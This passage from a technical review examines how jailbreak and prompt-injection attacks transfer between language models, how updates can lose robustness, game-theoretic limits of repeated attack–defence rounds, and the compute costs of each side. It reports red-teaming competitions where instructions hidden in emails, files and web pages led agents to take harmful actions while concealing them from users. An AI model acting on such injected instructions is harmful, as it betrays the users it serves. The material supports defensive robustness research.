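Meade and colleagues also optimised triggers directly on the resistant models. Triggers made for Llama2-7B-Chat failed on Llama2-13B-Chat and vice versa, even though the two models belong to the same family. But the triggers made for the 13B model raised its own rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average. An attack that barely works on the model it was made for is a poor test of transfer, so these failures partly reflect how little GCG achieved in the 24 hours allowed for each trigger.

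The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4, and they don't rule out the existence of a transferable trigger. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain some of the success against GPT-3.5-Turbo. The paper's later version, retitled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, describes the transfer as "poor and inconsistent".

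*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) also found limited transfer. GCG strings optimised on another open model succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests against Qwen3-8B. The paper's text lists the source model as a version of Tulu3-8B, but a table lists it as Qwen2.5-0.5B, an earlier and much smaller Qwen model. It is therefore unclear whether the strings transferred between different developers' models.

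### Transfer in two public competitions

Attacks written by people transfer more consistently. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a month-long competition in spring 2025 in which almost 2,000 participants tried to get agents based on 22 models to break their own rules. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 succeeded.

The organisers saved 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one saved attack per scenario, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten per scenario, most models broke them in close to 100%. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. Attacks carried over at a high rate between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Such models may share data, training methods and weights, and the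 result doesn't show which of these matters.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which participants hid instructions in emails, files and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. OpenAI reused these scenarios to test GPT-Red. About 272,000 attempts on 13 models produced 8,648 successes. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

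The organisers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks once on each model. They left out image-based attacks because some models couldn't read them. The next table groups the attacks by the model they originally beat.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
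| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks transfer mainly from robust models to vulnerable ones, as they did in the 2025 competition. Robust models are those that are hard to attack, and robustness is only loosely related to general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often.

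Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that work on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses in how language models follow instructions. Much the same pattern would appear if each attack simply had a certain strength and each model a threshold. An attack that passed the highest threshold would then pass all the lower ones, while most attacks that work on weak models would fail against strong ones.

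Neither account explains all the results. Attacks that had beaten Opus failed on some weaker models more than half the time, but these figures come from only 44 attacks. Part of this is also chance, because attacks often failed when the organisers repeated them on their original target. Participants could also develop an attack on an easy model and then adapt it for a harder one, which would make transfer to easier models look more general than it is.

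In the same tests, the saved attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model, because some of the attacks had been selected for beating the older one. But at most 369 of the 2,679 attacks could have been selected that way, and even if all of those worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rest would have succeeded on it about 36% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro is evidently better at resisting attacks made for other models. Nobody in the competition had attacked it directly, so the 16% is not an estimate of how often new attacks aimed at it would succeed.

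Some attacks also needed little adjustment between uses. One template that presented the conversation as a simulation worked, with small changes of wording, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The contrast with Meade and colleagues' results may come from the kind of attack, though neither competition tested this explanation. A template in ordinary language exploits the ability to follow instructions, which all these models have, while a GCG string depends on the exact weights of the models used to find it.

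### When an update loses protection

An update can make a model more robust on average and still expose inputs that the old version handled. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call these cases robustness negative flips. For $N$ test images, the rate is

$$\text{RNF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\, b_j$$

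where $a_j$ is 1 if the old model withstands the attack on image $j$, and $b_j$ is 1 if the new model does not. Each is otherwise 0. The researchers compute a new attack for each model, so this is not a test of whether old attacks transfer. It also depends on the strength of the search. If the search missed a harmful change for the old model, an image can count as newly exposed when it was never safe.

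A comparison of seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers, all built to resist attacks, found that between about 2% and 6% of images lost their protection even when a more robust classifier replaced a less robust one. In one such replacement, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. Of the 2,000 test images, 144 gained protection and 126 lost it (a flip rate of 6.30%), but the error rate shows only the net gain of 18.

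Their remedy starts from the new, more robust model and fine-tunes it on attacked images. For each attacked image $x'$, training reduces

$$\gamma\, L(\theta, x', y) + \alpha\, D(z, z_{\text{new}}) + \beta\, c\, D(z, z_{\text{old}})$$

The first term trains the model to give the right label. In the other terms, $z$, $z_{\text{new}}$ and $z_{\text{old}}$ are the scores that the model in training, the new model and the old model give to $x'$, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of scores are. The factor $c$ is 1 if the old model labels $x'$ correctly and 0 otherwise, so the model in training learns to imitate the old model only where the old model was right. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1 and set the balance between the terms.

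Angioni and colleagues tested this on ten replacements with relatively high flip rates. Fine-tuning lowered the average flip rate from about 4.9% to 4.7%, a difference of fewer than four images in 2,000, but the rate rose in three of the ten cases. Accuracy on ordinary images improved by 1.6 points. The benefit is clearer in comparison with an earlier method that tries to prevent new errors on ordinary images but ignores attacks. That method improved accuracy on ordinary images by 4.6 points but raised the average flip rate by 11 points. A developer who fixes only the regressions that ordinary users notice could therefore introduce many others.

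Language models also regress between versions. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu3-8B after successive stages of training, and Qwen3-4B before and after additional safety training. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps. The template attacks are a fixed set of older jailbreaks, while GCG and PAIR search for a new attack on each version.

| Version | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
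|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3, trained on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu3, after preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu3, after final reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B, after safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Safety training made Qwen more resistant to PAIR but much less resistant to GCG. A developer who tested only with PAIR would have concluded that the update made the model more robust. Tulu3 became easier to attack at each later stage of training, including preference training, although preference training seemed to protect the models in Meade and colleagues' study. The name of a training method is evidently a poor guide to robustness, because methods with the same name can use different data and have different goals.

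### What a library of old attacks can test

Developers can use a library of saved attacks to check whether earlier repairs still work. Running it on every release takes little compute, and all models get the same test. Each failure identifies an attack that works on the new version. Zou, Lin and colleagues suggest using the number of models an attack works on as a rough measure of its strength, which could help developers decide which attacks to keep.

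Each attack needs to be run several times, because even on the robust Claude and GPT models, a saved attack could be expected to work again only about half the time or somewhat more. If an attack succeeds in half of its runs, using five independent runs instead of one reduces the chance of missing it from 50% to about 3%.

Passing a test made up of saved attacks is much weaker evidence than failing one, especially if the attacks came from easier targets. None of the attacks saved from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so Opus would have had a perfect score on a test made up of them. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on Qwen because they had not transferred to any closed model, and they keep the stronger ones private to limit misuse. This is sensible, but it means researchers can't use the public set to compare the closed models in the competition. The organisers offer tests on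 the full collection on request, and they plan new competitions because saved attacks soon become outdated.

A library of successful attacks is also poorly suited to finding regressions, because it contains inputs that earlier models failed on, while a regression affects inputs that the previous version handled correctly. Developers can look for some regressions by rerunning attacks that failed on the old version, but the new version may be vulnerable to different attacks. They would therefore also need to search for new attacks on the cases where every attack on the old version failed.

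## What mathematics says about whether the rounds converge

Running saved attacks on each new version of the defence can't show where a long series of rounds would lead. The defender might reach a point where no new attack does better than the old ones, the two sides might cycle, or progress might stop early. Researchers have proved results of each kind, but only for games much simpler than real attack and defence.

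### Best responses in the two-by-two table

The invented table of two attacks and two defences is small enough to solve completely. Attack A1 succeeds at a rate of 0.1 against defence D1 and 0.6 against D2, while A2 succeeds at a rate of 0.8 against D1 and 0.2 against D2.

Suppose each side always plays its best response, the choice that does best against the opponent's current one. If the defender starts with D1, the attacker plays A2, which has a rate of 0.8 against D1, compared with 0.1 for A1. The defender answers with D2, which lowers the rate to 0.2. The attacker then switches to A1, which raises it to 0.6, and the defender returns to D1, which lowers it to 0.1. This cycle repeats forever, so the defender makes no lasting progress even though each repair works against the attack that prompted it.

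An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. No cell of this table is an equilibrium, since in each one either the attacker or the defender would rather switch. But the defender can also choose at random. If it plays D1 with probability $p$ and D2 otherwise, the two attacks succeed at the rates

$$s_1 = 0.1p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.6 - 0.5p$$

$$s_2 = 0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

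An attacker who knows $p$ uses the attack with the higher rate. As $p$ rises, $s_1$ falls and $s_2$ rises, so the higher of the two is as low as possible where they are equal:

$$0.6 - 0.5p = 0.2 + 0.6p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{0.4}{1.1} = \tfrac{4}{11}$$

The defender therefore plays D1 with probability 4/11 and D2 with probability 7/11. Each attack then succeeds at a rate of $0.6 - 0.5\times\tfrac{4}{11} \approx 0.418$, compared with 0.6 for the best single defence.

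The attacker can do the same calculation. If it plays A1 with probability $q$, its success rate is $0.8 - 0.7q$ against D1 and $0.2 + 0.4q$ against D2. These rates are equal at $q = 6/11$, where both are again 0.418. Neither side can gain by changing only its own mixture, so the two mixtures form an equilibrium, and moving second no longer helps.

The defender has to choose a defence at random for each new attempt and keep the choice hidden. Even then, randomising does little against an attacker who needs only one success. If each of ten independent attempts has a 41.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.6%.

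The two sides can also approach these proportions without solving equations. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each side responds to the opponent's whole record of choices instead of the latest one. Once D1 makes up more than 4/11 of the defender's record, the attacker switches to A2. Once A2 makes up enough of the attacker's record, the defender switches to D2, and the share of D1 falls. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the records approach an equilibrium in any finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

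However, the attacker's and defender's current choices may never settle. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar result for a common family of learning algorithms, whose average results approach an equilibrium while their actual choices keep cycling. A developer who releases only the latest version therefore doesn't get the protection that the average over all versions would provide.

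### Single classifiers and random mixtures

Real classifiers and attacks form a much larger game. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) asked whether a single classifier could be an equilibrium choice in it. Their classifiers label each point positive or negative. The attacker knows the classifier and the data distribution and can move each point up to a fixed distance, but incurs a small penalty for doing so, which represents a limited budget or a wish to avoid detection.

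Pinot and colleagues proved that no single classifier and single attack form an equilibrium in this game. Because the game penalises the attacker for moving points, the attacker moves only those it can push across the boundary between the labels. This removes the positive points from a strip on the positive side of the boundary, so any points left there are negative. The best classifier for the attacked data would label that strip negative, but the attacked classifier labels it positive, so no classifier is the best response to the best attack on it.

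The proof depends on penalising the attacker for moving points. Without a penalty, the attacker can push every point towards the boundary, even those that can't cross it. Pinot and colleagues give a simple case where the best boundary then stays where it was. This is an equilibrium, but not a useful one, because the defender can't reduce the damage.

They also proved that, for any single classifier, some random mixture does better in the worst case. The mixture uses the original classifier most of the time and otherwise uses the best response to the worst attack on the original. Attacks on one classifier tend to fail on the other. In a small illustration, the attacker could fool the original classifier on eight points. Adversarial training stopped five of these attacks but allowed four new ones, leaving seven. Choosing between two classifiers with equal probability left an average of 6.5.

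On CIFAR-10, a mixture of two networks kept 55% accuracy under an attack adapted to mixtures, compared with 42% for an adversarially trained network. But in 2022, Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag designed a stronger attack and found that such mixtures were more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained networks. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes exact best responses, because neither the trained networks nor the original attack was one.

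Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let the attacker choose at random as well. In their example, half of the data points lie at 0 on a line and are labelled negative. A quarter lie at −1 and a quarter at 1, all labelled positive, and the attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels points positive only to the left of −0.5, and the other only to the right of 0.5. The attacker can make either classifier wrong on every point.

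If the defender picks one of the two at random, the attacker can still move all the positive points to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong. But moving a negative point in either direction fools only one of the classifiers, so the error rate is a half plus a quarter, or 75%. The attacker should also choose the direction at random, because a defender who knew it could pick the classifier it doesn't fool and cut the error rate to 50%. Mixing these two classifiers helps, but it isn't the best possible defence, because a classifier that always answered "negative" would be wrong only half the time.

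Meunier and colleagues then proved that in the general game, where both sides randomise, the order of play does not affect the outcome, provided the loss is bounded and satisfies mild continuity conditions. The proof treats an attack as a new distribution of data. These distributions form a convex and compact set, and the expected loss is linear in each side's probabilities, which are the kind of conditions that minimax theorems need. The defender can get arbitrarily close to the equilibrium value, and can reach it exactly if it chooses from a finite set of classifiers. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) uses the same result to derive an equilibrium for a slightly different game.

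For $n$ fixed classifiers, Meunier and colleagues also give a method for finding the best mixture. After $T$ steps, the best mixture found so far is within

$$2\delta + \frac{2M\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the optimum, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\delta$ is the error in computing the attack. With four classifiers, losses of at most 1 and exact attacks, getting within 0.1 takes at most 1,600 steps, and getting within 0.01 takes at most 160,000. The guarantee doesn't apply if the networks themselves are still training. When the researchers trained mixtures of networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was more than a percentage point higher than with ordinary adversarial training. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

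### Alternating training that misses an equilibrium

Balcan and colleagues proved that alternating training of linear classifiers can fail even if a single classifier is an equilibrium choice. In their setting, the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and input $j$ has an average value of $y\mu_j$, so a larger $\mu_j$ makes it more informative. The inputs are independent given the label. The attacker can shift each input by up to $\varepsilon$, which is enough to cancel or reverse the input's connection with the label if $|\mu_j| \le \varepsilon$. Such inputs are called weak.

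Suppose a weak input averages $\mu = 0.01$ when the label is 1, and the attacker can change it by up to $\varepsilon = 0.02$. If the classifier gives the input a positive weight, the attacker subtracts 0.02 when the label is 1, so the average becomes −0.01. A classifier retrained on the attacked data gives the input a negative weight. The attacker then adds 0.02, the average becomes 0.03, and the next classifier gives the input a positive weight again. With enough weak inputs and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier keeps relying on them and never converges.

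At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts each weak input only far enough to make its average zero. The input carries no useful signal after that, so the best classifier gives it a weight of zero. The attacker can't gain by shifting it further, because the classifier ignores it. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium has this classifier. Alternating training doesn't reach the equilibrium because the attacker always makes the largest shift, which turns the weak input into a misleading signal that the next classifier learns to use.

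Unlike in the game of Pinot and colleagues, the attacker here is not penalised for changes that don't alter the answer, which is why a single classifier can be an equilibrium choice.

For a linear classifier, the defender can avoid the problem by putting the formula for the worst attack directly into the training objective:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\,\max\Big(0,\; 1 - y\,w\cdot x + \varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

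Here $w$ is the list of weights, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large ones. The sum over $|w_j|$ is the same worst-case reduction used to certify a linear classifier. Training now accounts for how the attacker will exploit a weight before setting that weight, instead of responding to the last attack.

Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with one strong input, which matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak ones. Accuracy after alternating training was 100% without an attack and 0% with one. After training with the formula, it was 70% in both cases. When the task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 20% with alternating training and about 80% with the formula.

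With one small training step on the weights after each attack, the two methods were about equally robust, but with two or three steps the alternating method got worse. The theorem is therefore more worrying for developers who fully retrain a model on the latest attacks than for those who use adversarial training with a single step between attacks.

For language models, Paulus and colleagues claim that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium. They treat each model as a table of answer probabilities that can be set separately for each prompt. The defender's best probabilities for a prompt then don't depend on how often the attacker uses that prompt, and a penalty for departing from the original model makes them unique. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so improving one answer can make another worse. The claim also doesn't cover whether joint training reaches the equilibrium.

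### Keeping every past opponent

The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, does reach an equilibrium in any finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side keeps a list of strategies, which can start with just one. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Solve the small game in which each side can use only its listed strategies, and find the equilibrium mixtures.
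2. Find each side's best response to the other's mixture from all the strategies in the full game.
3. Add these best responses to the lists, or stop if neither side can improve on the result of the small game.

In the two-by-two table, the method finishes in three passes:

| Pass | Listed defences | Listed attacks | Success rate in the small game | New strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | A1 | 0.1 | A2 |
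| 2 | D1 | A1, A2 | 0.8 | D2 |
| 3 | D1, D2 | A1, A2 | 0.418 | None |

The cycle disappears because the defender now accounts for A1 as well when it answers A2. The method must stop in any finite game, because every pass except the last adds at least one new strategy to the lists and there are only finitely many to add. When it stops, neither side has a better answer anywhere in the full game, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

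Each pass also gives an upper and a lower bound on the equilibrium value, and the gap between them measures how far the current mixtures are from equilibrium. The upper bound is the success rate of an ideal fresh attacker, which is the attacker's best response to the defender's mixture. The lower bound is the attacker's success rate when the defender plays its best response to the attacker's mixture. In the second pass, the bounds are 0.8 and 0.2.

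Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, apply the same idea to games with too many strategies to search. They use reinforcement learning to train each new strategy against a mixture of the old ones. The guarantee then depends on how well the training works, because a run that fails to find a better strategy looks the same as an equilibrium, where no better strategy exists. The lists of strategies may also have to grow very long before the method stops.

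This method replays old attacks, but its lists also include old defenders, and the final defender may be a mixture of several of them. In the nine Go rounds, each attacker trained only against the latest defender, and every finished defender was a single network.

### How many rounds a defender could need

Suppose there are $N$ possible attacks, some available defender resists them all, and the defender keeps its resistance to every attack it has been repaired against. After each successful attack, the developers repair the defender to resist it, which is always possible because a defender that resists every attack exists. Each attack can therefore succeed in at most one round, so there are at most $N$ successful rounds.

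For images and text, $N$ is far too large for this limit to be useful. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each can change by any whole number from −8 to 8, there are $17^{3072}$ possible changes, or about $10^{3780}$. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ different 20-word prompts. The limit becomes useful only if each repair stops a whole family of attacks and there are few families.

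Another approach limits the number of successful attacks by counting the possible defenders. Suppose there are $K$ candidates, at least one of which resists every attack, and the system answers each input by a majority vote among those that have handled every past attack correctly. An attack that fools the vote must fool at least half of these candidates, which the developers then remove. There can therefore be at most $\log_2 K$ successful attacks, or 19 for a million candidates. But for a network with ten million 32-bit weights, which has up to $2^{320{,}000{,}000}$ settings, the limit is 320 million successful attacks, and there are too many candidates to compute the vote.

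Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, studied a more practical loop. The loop trains a classifier, uses an attack procedure to find inputs that evade it, adds them to the training data and repeats until the procedure finds nothing new. At that point, the data includes every attack the procedure would make on the final classifier, along with attacks on earlier ones. The total loss on the data is therefore an upper bound on the total loss under the final attacks, and training has been reducing that bound.

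In experiments, the result was nearly optimal, and the loop could handle thousands of input features, compared with only 15 to 30 for an earlier method. If the attack procedure is only approximate, repeating it from random starting points gives a limit that holds with a certain probability. The guarantee covers only the attacks that this procedure would find, however many rounds the loop takes.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, ask what a defender can learn without knowing which changes the attacker may make. In their simplest setting, the learning program can consult a perfect attacker, which either finds an attack on a given example or confirms that none exists. They also assume that some predictor in the available class resists every attack.

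The number of attacks needed depends on the Littlestone dimension, $d$. This is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on any learner while choosing labels that still fit some predictor in the class. If the predictors differ only in where they place a cut-off on a line, and there are 1,024 possible cut-offs, $d$ is 10, because each example can halve the remaining possibilities. If the cut-off can be anywhere on the line, the halving can continue forever and $d$ is infinite.

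A program that learns from each attack can go through $m$ training examples repeatedly until a full pass produces no successful attack. At most $d$ attacks can succeed, so it needs at most $d+1$ passes and $m(d+1)$ calls to the attacker. Montasser and colleagues proved that robust learning of this kind is possible for every set of allowed changes if and only if $d$ is finite. Even linear classifiers with unrestricted weights have an infinite $d$, so the theorem gives them no such guarantee.

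Even if the attacker is imperfect, the program can learn to resist its future attacks, as long as the attacker doesn't learn or change its methods, but a new attacker could do much better. Montasser and colleagues also consider a defender that keeps updating while a real attacker tries to beat it, and they bound the total number of successful attacks in terms of $d$. Their methods are much more complicated than ordinary adversarial training, and they say the methods may not be easy to implement yet.

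### Why progress can stall after three rounds

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses the kind of process that Nie, Wallace and their colleagues ran with human writers, in which each model's errors are added to the next model's training data. The theory assumes that people can find all of a model's errors and that a perfect classifier exists. Each new training set weights the original data and the errors from each earlier round equally.

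If training were perfect, no model would repeat an earlier error. At most $1/\alpha$ models could then have an error rate above $\alpha$, because their errors would not overlap and each model would get more than a share $\alpha$ of all examples wrong. For $\alpha = 1\%$, that is at most 100 models, regardless of how many attacks are possible. But the error rate is an average over typical examples, and an attacker could concentrate on the 1% that a model still gets wrong.

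Real training leaves some errors, so suppose each model has an error rate of up to $\varepsilon$ on its training mixture. The original data makes up all of the first mixture, half of the second and a third of the third. The three models can therefore have error rates of up to $\varepsilon$, $2\varepsilon$ and $3\varepsilon$ on the original data. The second can also repeat a share $2\varepsilon$ of the first model's errors, and the third can repeat a share $3\varepsilon$ of either earlier model's errors. A majority vote fails only when at least two of the models are wrong. If the original data is representative, adding up the three pairs gives an error rate of at most

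$$\varepsilon\cdot 2\varepsilon + \varepsilon\cdot 3\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon\cdot 3\varepsilon = 11\varepsilon^2$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 5%, this is 2.75%. More rounds may not help much. Shirali and colleagues proved that, however long the process continues and however it weights the data and the votes, there are cases where the majority vote still has an error rate of at least $\varepsilon^2/8$, or about 0.03% in this example. In these cases, the models keep failing on the same small group of examples, which makes up so little of each earlier set of errors that a model can get it wrong and stay within its permitted error rate.

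Because some error is permitted, the model can also forget earlier rounds. By the twentieth round, each part of the mixture has a weight of 5%, so a model with a 5% error rate could get every example from one earlier round wrong.

Both figures are for the worst case, and the gap between 2.75% and 0.03% is large, so the theorem doesn't imply that every real process will stop improving after three rounds. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of attacks on an updated model appeared only in the longer run. But Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of sentence pairs, keeping only examples that one model had already labelled correctly, so that a model with no errors was known to exist. The average error still levelled off above zero over 20 or more rounds.

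Randomly labelled examples make the problem worse because every model gets many of them wrong, so they take up a growing share of the new data. A more elaborate design runs three rounds three times, carries the errors forward and combines the results by majority vote. It reduces the error rate to a multiple of $\varepsilon^3$ but needs nine rounds of data collection.

### Assumptions that practice breaks

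*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) notes that existing game-theoretic studies of adversarial training cover only toy models and players that don't change over time. The results above depend on different combinations of four assumptions that rarely hold in practice:

- Each side finds its exact best response. Meunier and colleagues point out that computing the worst attack is usually NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues add that researchers often test defences with poorly tuned attacks, and that when both sides adapt, each has to learn against an opponent that keeps changing.
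- The model has enough capacity to resist every attack and still do its job. If no available model can, one repair may have to undo another, as happens with D1 and D2, and the argument for at most $N$ rounds fails.
- The set of attacks stays fixed. A developer who lets a language model read images or use new tools gives attackers options that earlier rounds never covered.
- The defender has a perfect memory. Dai and colleagues' image classifier lost almost all of its added protection against one attack after two further updates. Replaying old attacks helps, but each one gets a smaller share of the training data as the collection grows, unless the developers train for longer.

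## Whether attack or defence grows more expensive

For real systems, the mathematical limits on the number of successful attacks are far too large to guarantee that the race will end. Developers can still make progress if each round makes the next successful attack more expensive, because attackers have little reason to mount an attack that costs more than it earns. Cryptographers judge ciphers in a similar way, by the effort needed to break them.

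### The cost of a stated success rate

Let $\tau$ be a success rate, such as 50%. The cost of reaching it against a defender $D$ is

$$C_\tau(D) = \min\{\,c : \text{spending up to } c \text{ per request succeeds on a share } \tau \text{ of requests}\,\}$$

The unit can be money, attempts, expert hours or computation. In this invented example, two models look equally weak after ten attempts:

| Attempts allowed per request | Requests broken, model A | Requests broken, model B |
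|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 75% | 20% |
| 6 | 85% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% |

At 10 cents an attempt, $C_{0.5}$ is 10 cents for model A and 60 cents for model B, while $C_{0.9}$ is a dollar for both. How the models compare therefore depends on $\tau$. An attacker who can try thousands of targets and needs only a few successes cares about the cost at a low success rate, where model B is much more expensive to attack. As with other measures of robustness, experiments give only an upper limit on the cost.

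In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation an attack uses in arithmetic operations, which allowed them to compare very different attacks. Each step of GCG runs the target model on 128 candidate strings, while a step of a template attack runs it once. The table shows the average number of operations per request, in trillions, that each attack needed to break half of the HarmBench requests within ten steps.

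| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, trained on example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu3-8B, after preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu3-8B, after final reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

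PAIR's success rate was 97% to 99% on all three Qwen models, so it doesn't show that the attack needed more than twice as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. The amount also varied by subject. On a Qwen model with extra safety training, template attacks needed about five times as much computation for requests about harassment as for requests about cybercrime.

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are well protected against GCG, whose compute rose 20-fold, but much less so against templates, whose compute rose 2.8-fold. The contrast is weaker than these figures suggest. The largest Qwen model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the same number of GCG steps takes about 15 times as much compute on it. The totals also include a judge model with eight billion parameters, which uses the same amount of compute whatever the target. On the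 smallest model, the target's replies could account for at most about 3 of the 8.2 trillion operations in the template attack, and the judge accounts for the rest. Because the judge's compute is fixed, the total grows by a smaller factor than the rest of the attack's compute does.

### How attack and defence scale together

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured the costs of both sides. They used ten Pythia models, which share a design and training data and range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion. They turned most of these into classifiers for six tasks:

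- whether an email is spam
- whether a film review is positive
- which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful
- which of two is more harmless
- whether two passwords match
- which of two words is longer

Attack success is easy to define for classifiers, since the attack only has to turn a right answer into a wrong one. A seventh task tested whether Qwen chat models refuse harmful requests.

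The attacker could add a short string to the end of the text. One attack tried random strings, another was GCG, and the third, BEAST, built its string piece by piece, keeping the most promising versions. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on nearly all film reviews and the largest on under 20%. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, model size made no difference.

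Spending more on the attack had a much steadier effect. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the attacker's computation, the results lay close to a line

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and the slope $a$ shows how quickly extra computation improves those odds. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, using 100 times as much computation multiplies the odds by 10, which raises a 2% success rate to about 17%.

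Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked some of the training examples, added the results to a growing pool and trained on 1,000 examples, some clean and some attacked, favouring recent attacks and those the model handled worst. They also strengthened the attack from 8 GCG steps to 64 as training went on, because the later models almost always withstood the weaker attack. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Large models needed fewer rounds than small ones to reach the same robustness, but more computation.

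To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues worked out how much computation GCG needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. Over the range they tested, the relationship was roughly

$$A = k\,D^{s}, \qquad s<1$$

where $A$ is the attacker's computation for one input, $D$ is the defender's total for adversarial training, and $k$ depends on the model. The exponent $s$, which is the slope of the line on logarithmic axes, was below 1 at every model size, so doubling the defender's computation forced the attacker to less than double its own. If $s$ were 0.7, for example, ten doublings would multiply the defender's cost by 1,024 and the attacker's by only 128.

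This is less favourable than the group's earlier results. Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, described those as proportional, meaning a developer had to double its spending on training to double what an attacker had to spend. Gleave, a co-author of the 2025 paper, added that the defender was already spending orders of magnitude more than the attacker. But the two totals are not directly comparable, because the defender trains once to protect every input, while the attacker's figure is for one input and rises with the number of inputs attacked.

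### Whether larger models will reverse the balance

The lines for larger models lay further in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues infer that, if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it. Each line would still have a slope below 1, so the reversal depends on models continuing to grow.

The experiments can't determine precisely how much larger models would have to be before attackers needed as much compute as defenders. Suppose the defender uses 1,000 times as much compute as the attacker, and each tenfold increase in model size triples the compute the attacker needs when the defender's compute stays the same. Closing the gap would then take a little over six tenfold increases. If each increase only doubled the attacker's compute, it would take about ten. The largest adversarially trained model in the study had 11.6 billion parameters,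 and six tenfold increases would bring that to more than 10 quadrillion.

Results for the models before adversarial training offer a partial check on the trend. For each task, Howe and colleagues fitted a line to show how the attack slope $a$ changed as models grew. A negative number means extra computation helped the attacker less on larger models. The last column shows how much of the variation in $a$ the line explains, from 0 to 1.

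| Models | Attack | Task | Change in attack slope per tenfold increase in size | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | GCG | Film reviews | −0.42 | 0.78 |
| Pythia | GCG | Helpfulness | −0.33 | 0.80 |
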